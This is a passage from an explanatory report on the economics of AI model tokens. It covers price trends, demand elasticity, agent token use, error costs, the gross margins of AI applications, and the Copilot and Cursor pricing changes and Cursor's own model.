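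Agents reach these limits quickly because they resend so much text. The 40-call job in the previous section sends 3.14 million input tokens. If it takes ten minutes, that is 314,000 tokens a minute, and an account limited to 400,000 could run only one such job at a time. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2025, tokens read from the cache did not count towards the input limit on most Claude models. Only about 13,700 of the job's tokens would then count each minute, and the same account could run 29 jobs at once. Caching can therefore matter as much for increasing capacity as for cutting the bill.

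Customers who cannot tolerate delays can pay to go ahead of others. In 2025 OpenAI began selling priority processing at a higher price per token, without requiring a long commitment. Anthropic's version that year required customers to commit to a certain number of tokens per minute for one month to a year.

A customer who reserves capacity rents a fixed amount of throughput by the hour, often through a cloud platform such as Azure or Amazon Bedrock, and pays for it whether or not any requests arrive. Suppose a reservation costs $60 an hour and can generate up to 18 million tokens an hour, while the metered price is $10 per million. The reservation is cheaper once the customer generates more than 6 million tokens an hour, a third of its capacity. A firm that uses half the capacity for twelve hours a day and none of it at night averages only a quarter, so it would pay $60 an hour for tokens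 that would cost $45 at the metered price. The firm might still accept the extra $15 an hour if an overloaded shared service at midday would cost it more. A developer who runs an open-weight model on a rented server faces the same calculation.

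## Why prices fall while bills rise

A developer's bill is the number of tasks times the tokens per task times the average price per token. In March 2023, a firm that sent GPT-4 10,000 customer questions a month, at 2,000 tokens each and $30 per million, paid $600 for input. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which according to Du beats GPT-4 on most benchmarks, could have processed the same input for $2. If the firm switched to Flash and added 1,000 agent jobs a month like the 40-call job priced earlier, at $2.09 each, it would pay about 65 cents per million tokens instead of $30, but its monthly bill would be three and a half times as large as in 2023.

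Arguments about AI prices often mix up three measures. The price of a fixed level of capability is what a buyer pays today for a model as good as, for example, GPT-4 was in 2023. The price of the newest model is what the strongest model on sale costs. The average price paid is total spending divided by total tokens, so it changes when buyers switch models, even if no seller changes a price.

### The price of old capability, new models and the average token

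Demirer and colleagues tracked these prices by scraping OpenRouter's public pages, partly through the Internet Archive. Their price data start in July 2023 and are daily from November 2024, and their analysis of token use starts in January 2025. They measured capability with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines eight tests of reasoning, science, coding and similar skills. They could match only 49 percent of the models to the index, but those models handled 87 percent of the tokens. Because OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology firms, the researchers also used daily records of individual firms' API use on Microsoft Azure up to June 2025.

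The researchers grouped models by their test scores and followed the lowest price in each group. For models of GPT-4's class, that price fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, halving about every two and a half months. Demirer and colleagues published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, which uses only the OpenRouter data and also reports a roughly thousandfold fall. In the German-language blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes the article's comparison with long-distance phone calls, which became about 90 percent cheaper over 15 years after deregulation. The article attributes the fall in AI prices to better designs and training, which let smaller models reach the same score, to better hardware and serving software, which make a given model cheaper to run, and to competition among sellers.

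The thousandfold figure tracks the cheapest model at each performance level, which may have few users. It also depends on test scores, and the test questions may have been in a model's training data. A cheap model can therefore match GPT-4's score and still do worse on a developer's own task. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter data up to October 2026 and finds that the quality-adjusted price of inference falls by about 70 percent a year. At that rate, the price falls elevenfold in two years, which is probably closer to what a typical buyer gained.

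Creators rarely cut the price of a closed model after launch. In Demirer and colleagues' data, closed models changed price in 1.8 percent of weekly observations and open-weight models in 5.5 percent. Weighted by tokens, the figures were 0.9 and 10.5 percent. New closed models often launched at their predecessor's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the fall in prices to new models rather than to cuts on existing ones. A developer who stays on the same closed model therefore gets almost none of the saving, and has to test and move to a newer one to benefit.

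The average price OpenRouter's customers paid barely moved in 2025, staying at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. As capability got cheaper, they bought better models, and the capability score of the median token rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by December. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose.

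These averages leave out caching discounts, which Demirer and colleagues could not observe. The omission matters more now that most of the tokens agents send come from a cache. The average price paid has probably fallen in 2026, though the 2025 figures cannot show by how much.

### How strong the "Super-Moore" evidence is

Du reports that token prices fell 600-fold, from $60 per million for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. This compares the most expensive model of 2020 with a cheap model of 2025. The later model is far better, so the figure doesn't measure the price of a fixed level of capability. It also doesn't measure the price of the newest strong model.

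Du also sorted models by input price and fitted a steady rate of decline to each group. The name "Tiered Super-Moore" refers to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Du treats this as a halving of price over the same period.

| Group | Input price per million tokens | Time for the price to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
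| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19 percent |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31 percent |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3 percent |

The study draws on thousands of records, but these curves are fitted to 62 prices that Du compiled by hand. The curves fit poorly, and the flagship one barely describes what happened.

Grouping models by price also distorts the result, because a product line that gets cheaper drops out of its group. OpenAI's main model cost $30 in March 2023, $10 that November, $5 in May 2024 and $2 in April 2025, so its price halved about every six and a half months. Du presents this as the typical path of a mid-priced model, although the first two prices are above that group's $5 ceiling. The curve fitted to the group starts at $60.73 and takes more than five years to fall to $5, so Du cannot have applied the stated price limits consistently.

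According to Du, flagship prices held up because of a premium for reasoning models, which cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. That figure averages four quarterly ratios of 83, 19, 0.5 and 23. In the quarter with the 0.5 ratio, DeepSeek's R1 cost 55 cents, less than the comparison models. Du infers that the premium reflects market power rather than cost. R1's price shows that reasoning can be sold cheaply, but it is weak evidence of what it cost OpenAI to run a different model. It is safer to conclude from Du's data that cheap models became cheaper while the price of the strongest models followed no steady trend.

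### Price changes in 2026

Most list prices that changed in 2026 fell. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic cancelled an increase planned for 1 September, which would have raised Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Sacra describes OpenAI's price cuts as aggressive. In mid-August, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth.

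A less visible change has raised costs. Since Claude 4.7, Anthropic has used a new tokenizer that produces about 30 percent more tokens for the same text, according to the pricing page that AllMind quotes. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the input price fell by a third, from $3 to $2 per million tokens. But text that used to make a million tokens now makes about 1.3 million and costs $2.60, so the real cut was about 13 percent. A customer who moved to a model with the new tokenizer at the same list price would have paid about 30 percent more for the same text.

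The same adjustment applies to Anthropic's strongest models. Du lists Claude Opus, then the top model, at $15 per million input tokens. Opus 5.5 costs $4, but the top model is now Fable, which costs $8, or $10.40 after adjusting for the same amount of text. The price of the best Claude model has therefore fallen by about 30 percent.

Lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to the company's amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use and other changes must have added about $6 billion, about ten times the reduction.

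### Measuring how buyers respond to price

Whether cheaper tokens raise or lower total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) states that when the price falls, spending rises if the elasticity is above one, stays the same if it is exactly one, and falls if it is below one. If the price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, buyers use 1.41 times as many tokens and spend 29 percent less. If the elasticity is 1.5, they use 2.83 times as many and spend 41 percent more.

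Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use. If competition keeps prices equal to costs and the elasticity is above one, cheaper tokens lead the industry to use more computing resources in total.

Estimating the elasticity is difficult because better models cost more and also sell more. A simple comparison of prices and sales makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues got around this by comparing providers that run the same open-weight model. They used 32,539 daily observations and this equation:

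log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ log(speed) + β₃ log(delay) + β₄ log(context window) + γ + δ + error

Here β₁ is the elasticity, with a minus sign because higher prices reduce sales. The term γ accounts for whatever affects one model on one day, such as publicity after a launch, and δ accounts for lasting differences between providers, such as reputation. Suppose three companies host the same Llama model and one cuts its price by 10 percent on a Tuesday. The method measures how the number of tokens that company sells changes relative to its usual level and to the other two companies that day.

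| What the researchers held constant | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 |
| The model on that date, and each provider's usual level for the model | −1.11 |

The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the 95 percent range runs from roughly −0.7 to −1.5. The true value could be above or below one in magnitude.

Even a precise elasticity estimate would measure how readily buyers switch between providers, and switching is easier than deciding to use more AI. If two providers each serve 100 million tokens and one cuts its price by 10 percent, it might grow to 111 million while the other shrinks to 89 million. The first provider's elasticity is about 1.1, but the market has not grown. OpenRouter's software also chooses the provider for many requests and favours low prices, so part of the response comes from automatic routing rather than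 customers' decisions. The method cannot cover closed models, because their prices hardly differ between sellers.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market-wide response to price is smaller than their estimate, and that cheaper tokens are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They leave the long run open. A price difference that lasts a few days cannot show what happens when a firm spends six months building a product that would have been too expensive at last year's prices.

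### The dispute over total spending

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues for the Jevons effect, claiming that each tenfold price fall expands the market more than tenfold. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* also predicts an elasticity above one, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Both give a plausible mechanism, but neither estimates the elasticity.

Spending has grown. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly usage on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Paid revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. But OpenRouter was also gaining customers, and its revenue grew faster than that of the largest model creators.

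Rising spending alone doesn't show that low prices caused it, because models improved over the same period and buyers would have wanted more tokens even at constant prices. In Anthropic's third quarter, the $600 million of cuts and discounts amounted to a price reduction of about 3 percent, while revenue before deducting them grew by about 52 percent. Dividing the growth by the price reduction gives an elasticity of about 15, which is implausibly high. Most of the growth must have come from something else, such as better models, new customers and longer agent jobs.

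Token counts can also overstate how much usage buyers would pay for. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts token growth at four to seven times a year, but notes that part of this volume comes from AI summaries that companies add to search results unrequested. Some of it, particularly in the Chinese price war, also depends on below-cost prices and would disappear if they rose. Aubakirova and colleagues found demand on OpenRouter fairly insensitive to price overall, though with some signs of a Jevons effect.

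Releases of cheap models offer slightly better evidence that low prices can expand the market. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model that was not among the strongest, Demirer and colleagues found that total token use on OpenRouter rose as people used the new model, while other models lost little usage. But they tracked usage for only about 20 days on either side of the launch, and other events may have contributed to the rise.

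On this evidence, cheaper tokens have probably helped to raise spending by making new uses affordable, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Why agents use so many tokens

Tokens per task have grown mainly because of agents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on repairing 500 real software bugs, four times each. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. If token prices fell a hundredfold, the agent's job would still cost 12 times what the chat cost before the fall.

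Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching, because agents resend their history. Requests have also grown. According to Zhang and colleagues, coding agents on OpenRouter sent 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October.

The additional tokens often achieve little. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each fault by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Moonshot's Kimi K2 also used about 2 million more tokens on faults that no model could repair than on faults that every model could, while the difference for GPT-5 was under half a million.

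A low price per token can therefore still mean a high price per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per fault than GPT-5. Even if all those extra tokens came from the cache at 30 cents per million, they would add 45 cents to each repair.

The cost of a single job is also hard to know in advance. The most expensive of the four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller spread, about 1.34-fold, when it reran identical instructions, and the level of detail in the instructions did not change that spread. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use, the predictions were consistently too low and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Developers will probably do better to budget from records of past jobs, since *Can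 your AI agent be cheaper?* found that the range of costs for a task is easy to predict, even though the cost of any one run is not.

### When a mistake costs more than the model

Many buyers spend their savings on better models because a wrong answer can cost far more than the tokens. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express this as a total cost for each answer:

total cost = C + λ_L × L + λ_E × E

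C is the bill for the call, L is the waiting time and λ_L is what a second of waiting costs the user. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and λ_E is what the user would pay to avoid one mistake. The best model is the one with the lowest average total. If waiting time is equal, the more expensive model is worth buying when

λ_E > (extra cost per answer) ÷ (reduction in the error rate)

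Suppose a cheap model reads an invoice for 0.1 cents and gets 6 in 100 wrong, while a better one costs 3 cents and gets 2 in 100 wrong. The better model costs 30 times as much per invoice, but it is cheaper overall if each error costs more than 2.9 cents ÷ 0.04, or about 73 cents, to fix. An error costs more than that if an employee needs a few minutes to find and correct it.

Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on difficult mathematics questions and found that reasoning models were worth their extra cost once a mistake cost more than 1 cent. When a minute of delay cost $10, that threshold rose to $10 per mistake, so a slow reasoning model can suit an overnight report but not a shopping site.

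Zellinger and Thomson also tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes a question to a larger one when it is unsure. Sending every question to the large model was usually better once a mistake cost at least 10 cents. But one cascade did better than the large model alone at error costs of up to $10,000. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was fairly weak by itself, but the results suggest that a first model should be judged by how reliably its uncertainty signals a wrong answer.

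The cost of a mistake is hard to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson assume an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. They estimate that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that a given error leads to a lawsuit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or 1 in 1,500, so the expected cost of an error is about $333. Elsewhere in the calculation they round this to $1,000. Both figures count only the doctor's legal costs. Including the harm to the patient would make the cost much higher, which strengthens their case for using the best model.

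The argument is weaker where software can catch the mistakes. An agent that repairs code can run the tests and try again, so the relevant figure is the cost per completed task, which PitchBook calculates as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. PitchBook says a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries is not cheaper, but by its own formula that model costs three-quarters as much.

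The result changes when a person has to check each attempt. PitchBook's typical agent task uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, which cost 48 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. If Opus succeeds on the first try and a review costs $1, the total is $1.48. A model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries costs 36 cents in tokens and $3 in reviews, or $3.36. PitchBook also points out that a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again, so the cheaper model may need more than three tries or never succeed.

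## The margins of a product built on a rented model

An application developer pays for a model by the token but often charges its own customers by the month. A subscriber's payment stays the same whatever the subscriber does, while the model company's bill rises with use. The gross profit on one customer in one month is

revenue − (tokens used × price per token) − hosting and support

One more use of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing. The blogger Nicolo (2026), in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software*, puts the gross margin at 75 to 85 percent. Margins that high let software companies spend heavily on winning customers, since each new customer would repay the spending over the following years. When every click triggers a paid call to a model, each use adds to the company's costs, so a new customer may not repay that spending.

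### A hundred subscribers

Suppose a firm has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Ninety of them use $4 of tokens, and ten use $150.

| | Ordinary month | Heavy users double their use |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Tokens for the 90 light users | $360 | $360 |
| Tokens for the 10 heavy users | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Left for hosting, support and everything else | $140 | −$1,360 |
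| Share of revenue | 7 percent | −68 percent |

The average customer looks profitable in the first month, but ten customers account for four-fifths of the token bill. If one light user became a heavy one, the firm would lose $6 that month before paying for hosting. Growing to a thousand subscribers with the same habits would leave the margin at the same 7 percent. A flat price also attracts the customers who cost the most to serve, because they get the best deal.

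Raising the price to $30 would lift the margin to 38 percent if every subscriber stayed. But light users get the least for their money and are more likely to cancel. If 30 of them left, the margin would be 17 percent. Limiting each subscriber to $40 of tokens would raise the margin to 62 percent, provided the heavy users accepted the limit.

Something similar happened to Harvey, the legal AI company. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50 percent at the start of 2026 to minus 50 percent by June. Use jumped after Harvey updated its agents in March, and the company says its token use rose twentyfold during the year. The margin figures come from one unnamed person, and Harvey declined to comment on them.

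### How GitHub Copilot moved from requests to credits

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, is a public example of the change. Until June 2026, each plan included a monthly allowance of "premium requests". A short question and an instruction that kept an agent working for hours could cost the user the same amount. Subscribers who ran out could continue on a cheaper model.

GitHub (2026) announced that it would replace these requests with credits on 1 June. *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026) dates the announcement to 27 April. One credit is worth one cent, and each task uses credits based on its input, output and cached tokens, priced at the model's published API rates. GitHub said Copilot had grown from an assistant inside the code editor into a system that runs long sessions across whole projects, and that this use was "becoming the default". It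 said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference and could no longer sustain that. It also expected the change to make the service more reliable and reduce the need to restrict heavy users. GitHub didn't publish its costs, but its explanation is consistent with the calculation for the hundred subscribers.

Plan prices stayed the same. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, and suggestions for the next edit still used no credits on paid plans. GitHub removed the cheaper fallback model. Automated code reviews began to use minutes on GitHub's rented machines as well as credits. People who had paid for a year kept the request system until their plan expired, but GitHub raised the number of requests that each model used.

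In April, GitHub promised individual subscribers credits equal to their monthly fee. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, the company has since added a "flex allotment", so the plans now include usage worth more than the fee.

| Plan | Monthly price | Included usage at API rates | Share of the usage that equals the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | $10 | $15 | 67 percent |
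| Copilot Pro+ | $39 | $70 | 56 percent |
| Copilot Max | $100 | $200 | 50 percent |

If GitHub paid list prices for its tokens, it would lose money on any Max subscriber who used more than half the allowance. It can offer these plans because many subscribers don't use their full allowance, unused credits expire each month, and a buyer of GitHub's size probably pays less than list price. GitHub can also shrink the flex allotment as model prices change without changing the plan's price. A Pro subscriber now costs GitHub at most $15 at list prices, plus the free completions, until the subscriber agrees to pay for more, whereas the old quota set no clear limit.

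GitHub pools the credits of all of a business customer's employees. Business seats came with $19 of credits a month, or $30 during a promotion from June to August. If each of the hundred subscribers had a separate $20 allowance, the heavy users would stop at $20 and the token bill would be $560, leaving a margin of 72 percent. If they shared a pool of $2,000, the light users' unspent credits would cover the heavy users' extra usage, the bill would be $1,860, and the margin would be back at 7 percent. Pooling therefore benefits business customers and makes GitHub depend more on buying tokens below the list price.

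Many users were shocked. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) reported that some had used up a month's allowance in less than a day, and that GitHub's own estimates put some people's earlier monthly use at thousands of dollars. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes*. In TechSpot's smaller examples, a request to build Minesweeper with Claude Haiku 4.5 used 94 credits, and a couple of code changes used 5,000, a quarter of the monthly allowance on the $100 plan. Costs depended heavily on the model. A million output tokens cost about $1.25 on the small GPT-5.4 nano and $30 on GPT-5.5.

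Most people who post their bills online have alarming ones, but Henri Kinnunen, a developer, is one of the satisfied users in TechSpot's account. He used only 161 credits in a productive day by making small, deliberate changes. At that rate, he would use 3,220 credits over 20 working days, more than twice what the $10 plan includes. Even a careful professional would therefore need the $39 plan, which was not apparent under the old pricing.

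On the day of the switch, GitHub let companies set a spending limit for each employee, and it kept sign-ups closed to new individual subscribers for some weeks afterward (GitHub, 2026). New business customers paying by card or PayPal could sign up again from September, but they had to pay for each seat before its user got access (GitHub, 2026). GitHub also gives paying subscribers a 10 percent discount when they let Copilot choose the model, which suggests that automatic selection saves GitHub money or capacity. In the same months, it changed the default effort for its code reviews from "Lite" to "Balanced", which probably uses more credits for customers who never check the setting.

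### Charging for use or for results

Cursor, the coding tool, had made the same move a year earlier. Until June 2025, its $20 plan included 500 fast requests a month. The company replaced them with $20 of model use at API prices, and many customers ran into limits or charges they hadn't expected. In July it apologised for how it had handled the change and offered refunds. Poor communication can explain only part of the reaction, because GitHub's customers were angry even after five weeks' notice and a preview of their bills. Customers had also learned how much more they had been getting than they paid for.

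Credits protect the seller's margin by moving the uncertainty to the customer. Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst quoted by Foley, points out that factors such as the number of tokens processed are hard to predict and govern. Credits also invite customers to compare the seller's price with the model provider's. In *7 Ways to Handle Your AI Gross Margin Problem*, Rajaram (2026) quotes Christina Cacioppo, who runs the compliance software company Vanta. She says customers who see a price per token reply that "you've just marked up a Claude token 4X" and ask whether the product is four times as good as Claude. A fourfold markup gives a gross margin of 75 percent, the bottom of the range software companies are used to. Vanta has chosen to absorb its token costs for now. About a quarter of its customers use its agent, and Cacioppo expects that raising this to three-quarters would make customers noticeably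 less likely to leave.

Intercom, which sells customer service software, priced its support agent, Fin, at 99 cents for each customer question it resolved. Intercom counted a question as resolved if the customer confirmed it or left without asking for more help. A buyer can compare this price with a support worker's wages without knowing what a token is.

Intercom then carries the risk of failure, because it pays for the tokens in every conversation but earns money only from those Fin resolves. If a conversation costs 20 cents in tokens and Fin resolves half of them, Intercom earns an average of 49.5 cents per conversation, a 60 percent margin. If Fin resolves a quarter, the margin falls to 19 percent, and at a fifth the company loses money. Spending 10 cents more per conversation on a better model would pay off only if it resolved more than 10 additional conversations in every hundred. Charging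 per resolution, unlike charging per token, gives the seller a reason to buy quality that customers notice. It also gives the seller a reason to count customers who gave up as resolved.

Rajaram, an investor in software companies, advises founders to charge for something the product controls. An agent that writes sales emails can ensure that the email is delivered, but getting a meeting also depends on the seller's offer and the recipient's timing. Google has the data to charge advertisers for each sale but still charges for clicks. Even when the product controls the result, one agent run may cost ten times as much as another for the same user on a different day. Agents also still fail often. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey by an investment firm, found that almost half of the companies reported that a person had to step in on at least 30 percent of their agents' tasks.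 A seller paid by result has to cover the cost of those people too, or go unpaid for the tasks.

### What margins AI applications report

The most widely quoted margins come from ICONIQ, which invests in software companies and has an interest in showing that AI products can make money. In its *2026 State of AI* (January 2026), companies building AI products expected an average gross margin of about 52 percent in 2026. The average was 41 percent in 2024, according to SaaStr, a publication for software founders. Companies that worked on both models and the product reported 53 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that built only the application.

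These figures come from a survey of executives, and the 2026 figure was a forecast made before agents multiplied Harvey's costs. According to SaaStr, a later ICONIQ survey of about 305 executives, from the second quarter of 2026, found that margins were rising. Harvey's margin was collapsing in the same months. The average margin can rise while margins fall for the products with the most active agents.

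The consultancy BCG, which sells advice to established software companies, gives them a similar planning figure of 50 to 60 percent for new AI products in the short term. A young company that spends 65 percent of its revenue on sales, development and administration makes a profit of 15 percent of revenue at a margin of 80 percent, but a loss of 13 percent at a margin of 52 percent. ICONIQ's companies also spent a larger share of their budgets on inference as their products grew, 23 percent compared with 20 percent, whereas growth used to make software cheaper to run per customer.

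Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, tries to trace profit through the whole supply chain, using public filings and estimates. He gives every price in dollars a year per watt of computing power. Electricity costs $0.80, a data centre charges about $2, a company that rents out chips charges $9, and a seller of tokens charges $15. If the application's margin is 40 percent, its customers pay $25. Tunguz reports that applications then take 40 percent of all the gross profit in the chain, more than anyone else. But he counts everything customers pay as somebody's gross profit, so the application's share always equals the margin assumed for it.

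Tunguz's figures for the price of computing are better founded, and they are worrying for application developers. CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, earned about $9 per watt in the third quarter of 2026. Its chief executive said new four- and five-year contracts were moving to between $20 and $25 per watt. If a token seller paid $20 and kept the same markup, it would charge $33, which is more than the application's customers pay in his example. Newer chips produce more tokens per watt, so the true squeeze on margins would be milder. Still, developers who budget for steadily cheaper tokens are counting on efficiency to rise faster than the price of hardware.

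### Four ways to cut the token bill, and why they don't add up

Developers have four common ways to reduce the cost of a task: caching, shorter prompts, cheaper models for easy work, and a model of their own. Each reduces quality or flexibility, or takes up engineers' time. They also interfere with one another, as in the 40-call agent job on Claude Opus 5.5, which cost $13.36 without caching and $2.09 with it.

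Caching saves by far the most here and doesn't change the answers, though it limits how developers can arrange their prompts.

A developer can shorten the context by dropping or summarising old material. Suppose the model writes a 5,000-token summary after the twentieth call, and the program continues with only the original prompt and that summary. This cuts the bill from $13.36 to $9.38 without caching, but only from $2.09 to $2.01 with it, because rereading old text was already cheap and writing the summary costs 10 cents. If the agent then has to repeat two steps because the summary left out a detail, the 8-cent saving is gone. Summaries are still necessary when a job would otherwise outgrow the context window.

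Sending easy work to a cheap model can save much more. The help feature from the first section costs 1.2 cents per question on Opus 5.5 and 0.03 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5. If software sends 80 percent of the questions to Haiku, the average falls to about 0.26 cents. But the software may misjudge which questions are easy, and as with the invoices, the saving has to outweigh the cost of the extra mistakes. If Haiku gets two more wrong than Opus in every hundred questions it answers, using it saves money only when a wrong answer costs less than about 58 cents. Nicolo describes a similar trade-off, in which a cheaper model protects the margin but may send users to a competitor with a better product.

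Switching to a cheaper model partway through a long job can cost more, because the new model can't read the old one's cache. The twentieth call of the agent job costs 5 cents on Opus. Sending only that call to Claude Sonnet 5.5, at half the list price, costs 16 cents, because Sonnet has to read all 77,000 tokens of history at the full input rate. Haiku would do it for less than a cent. So developers save money by routing whole jobs, or by moving single calls to a much cheaper model, and rarely by moving them between adjacent models on the price list.

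Some work doesn't need a model. Rajaram reports that Notion noticed agents writing the same database query every morning, and now runs such fixed steps as ordinary code. Vercel, which hosts web applications, sees its business customers try a task on one of the strongest models and then move it to a cheaper open-weight one. By October, open-weight models received more than a quarter of the AI spending that passed through its gateway. Silvia, a personal finance company, runs fine-tuned models on its own hardware. Its chief executive says that work which cost about $5,000 on one of the leading models now costs 97 percent less. That figure doesn't include the cost of the engineers who made the change possible.

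### Cursor's own model

Cursor is the best-known application developer that has trained its own model to replace some of the models it rents. It sold programmers access to other companies' models while Anthropic sold them Claude Code, so its largest suppliers were also its rivals. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) dates Composer 2.5 to 18 May 2026.

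Starting from a finished model spared Cursor the most expensive general training. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, outlines the method for the previous version, Composer 2. Cursor first trained Kimi on more text. Then it used reinforcement learning on realistic Cursor sessions, in which the model attempted many tasks and training strengthened whatever led to success. Earlier versions of Composer set up and checked the practice environments. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Cursor followed the same method for version 2.5. Handy AI reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85 percent of the computing that went into Composer 2.5.

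Composer 2.5 is a specialized coding model. In a Cursor chart reproduced in The Decoder, it matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on CursorBench, a test of coding tasks, at less than a dollar per task, while the competing models cost up to $11. Cursor made both the model and the test, but the independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task, which broadly supports Cursor's results.

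For a long job, the saving is smaller than it looks from the price list. The table compares Composer's launch prices with Anthropic's current prices for the 40-call job, assuming Composer charges nothing extra for writing to the cache.

| Model | Input | Cache read | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.77 |
| Composer 2.5, fast | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 | $2.51 |
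| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $2.09 |

Composer's input and output prices are an eighth of those for Opus 5.5, but the job costs more than a third as much because cache reads cost 20 cents per million tokens on both models. The fast version of Composer, which is the default for interactive use, costs more than Opus at normal speed. Sonnet 5.5, which came out later, costs only 27 cents more than standard Composer. Cursor presumably runs Composer for less than it charges, which gives it a margin. When Cursor resells Claude, Anthropic takes that part of the margin.

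A firm with its own model pays for training up front and has to recover that money before the model falls behind. Suppose training costs $10 million and the model saves $1.32 a job, the difference in cost between Opus and standard Composer. The firm needs about 7.6 million jobs to break even, or some 42,000 a day if the model stays competitive for six months. Most start-ups, unlike Cursor, don't have that volume. The firm also has to keep its rented servers busy, as any inference provider does.

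Cursor is still dependent on others, since it needs somebody to keep publishing good open models. Tunguz says it chose a Chinese model for practical rather than ideological reasons, because it was the best open model available. Kimi K2.5 cost $0.60 per million input tokens when Claude Opus cost $5. Cursor did not at first tell customers what Composer was built on. According to The Decoder, Cursor was already training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceX and xAI in May, using ten times the computing power. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed the product Grok Build. Few application developers will be able to train a model from scratch, but having its own model mattered to Cursor again in September, when OpenAI moved to end their contract.

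Harvey took the cheaper half of this route. In August it released a model trained further from Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model. Its gross margin turned positive again after that launch and other changes to its use of AI, so the improvement can't be credited to the new model alone. Decagon, which makes customer service agents, now sends 80 percent of queries to its own models, and Abridge is building a clinical model on open weights from Nvidia. Anthropic told an investor forum that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic was defending its own sales, but the claim is plausible, and it would mean that developers still rent a model for difficult work while moving most of their queries elsewhere.

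### The dispute over "wrappers"

Critics call a product a wrapper when it adds little to a rented model beyond an interface and some instructions. They argue that such a product can't keep an advantage, because a competitor can rent the same model on the same day at the same price and imitate the instructions by watching what the product does. When the model improves, every competing product improves with it. Competition should then push the price down towards the token bill, until the developer earns little more than a reseller would. Vanta's customers were making this argument when they asked whether its product was four times as good as Claude.

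Defenders reply that customers are paying for much more than the model's answers. A contract tool for lawyers has to fit into the firm's document system, follow its rules on who may read each file, and record who approved what. These connections take a long time to build, and a customer that leaves has to build them again. A product in daily use also collects data that nobody can rent, such as which suggestions programmers accepted. A company that already has customers can offer them a new feature immediately, while a newcomer with a better feature has to find customers one at a time. SaaStr draws this lesson from ICONIQ's January survey and predicts that companies with a deep understanding of specific workflows will win.

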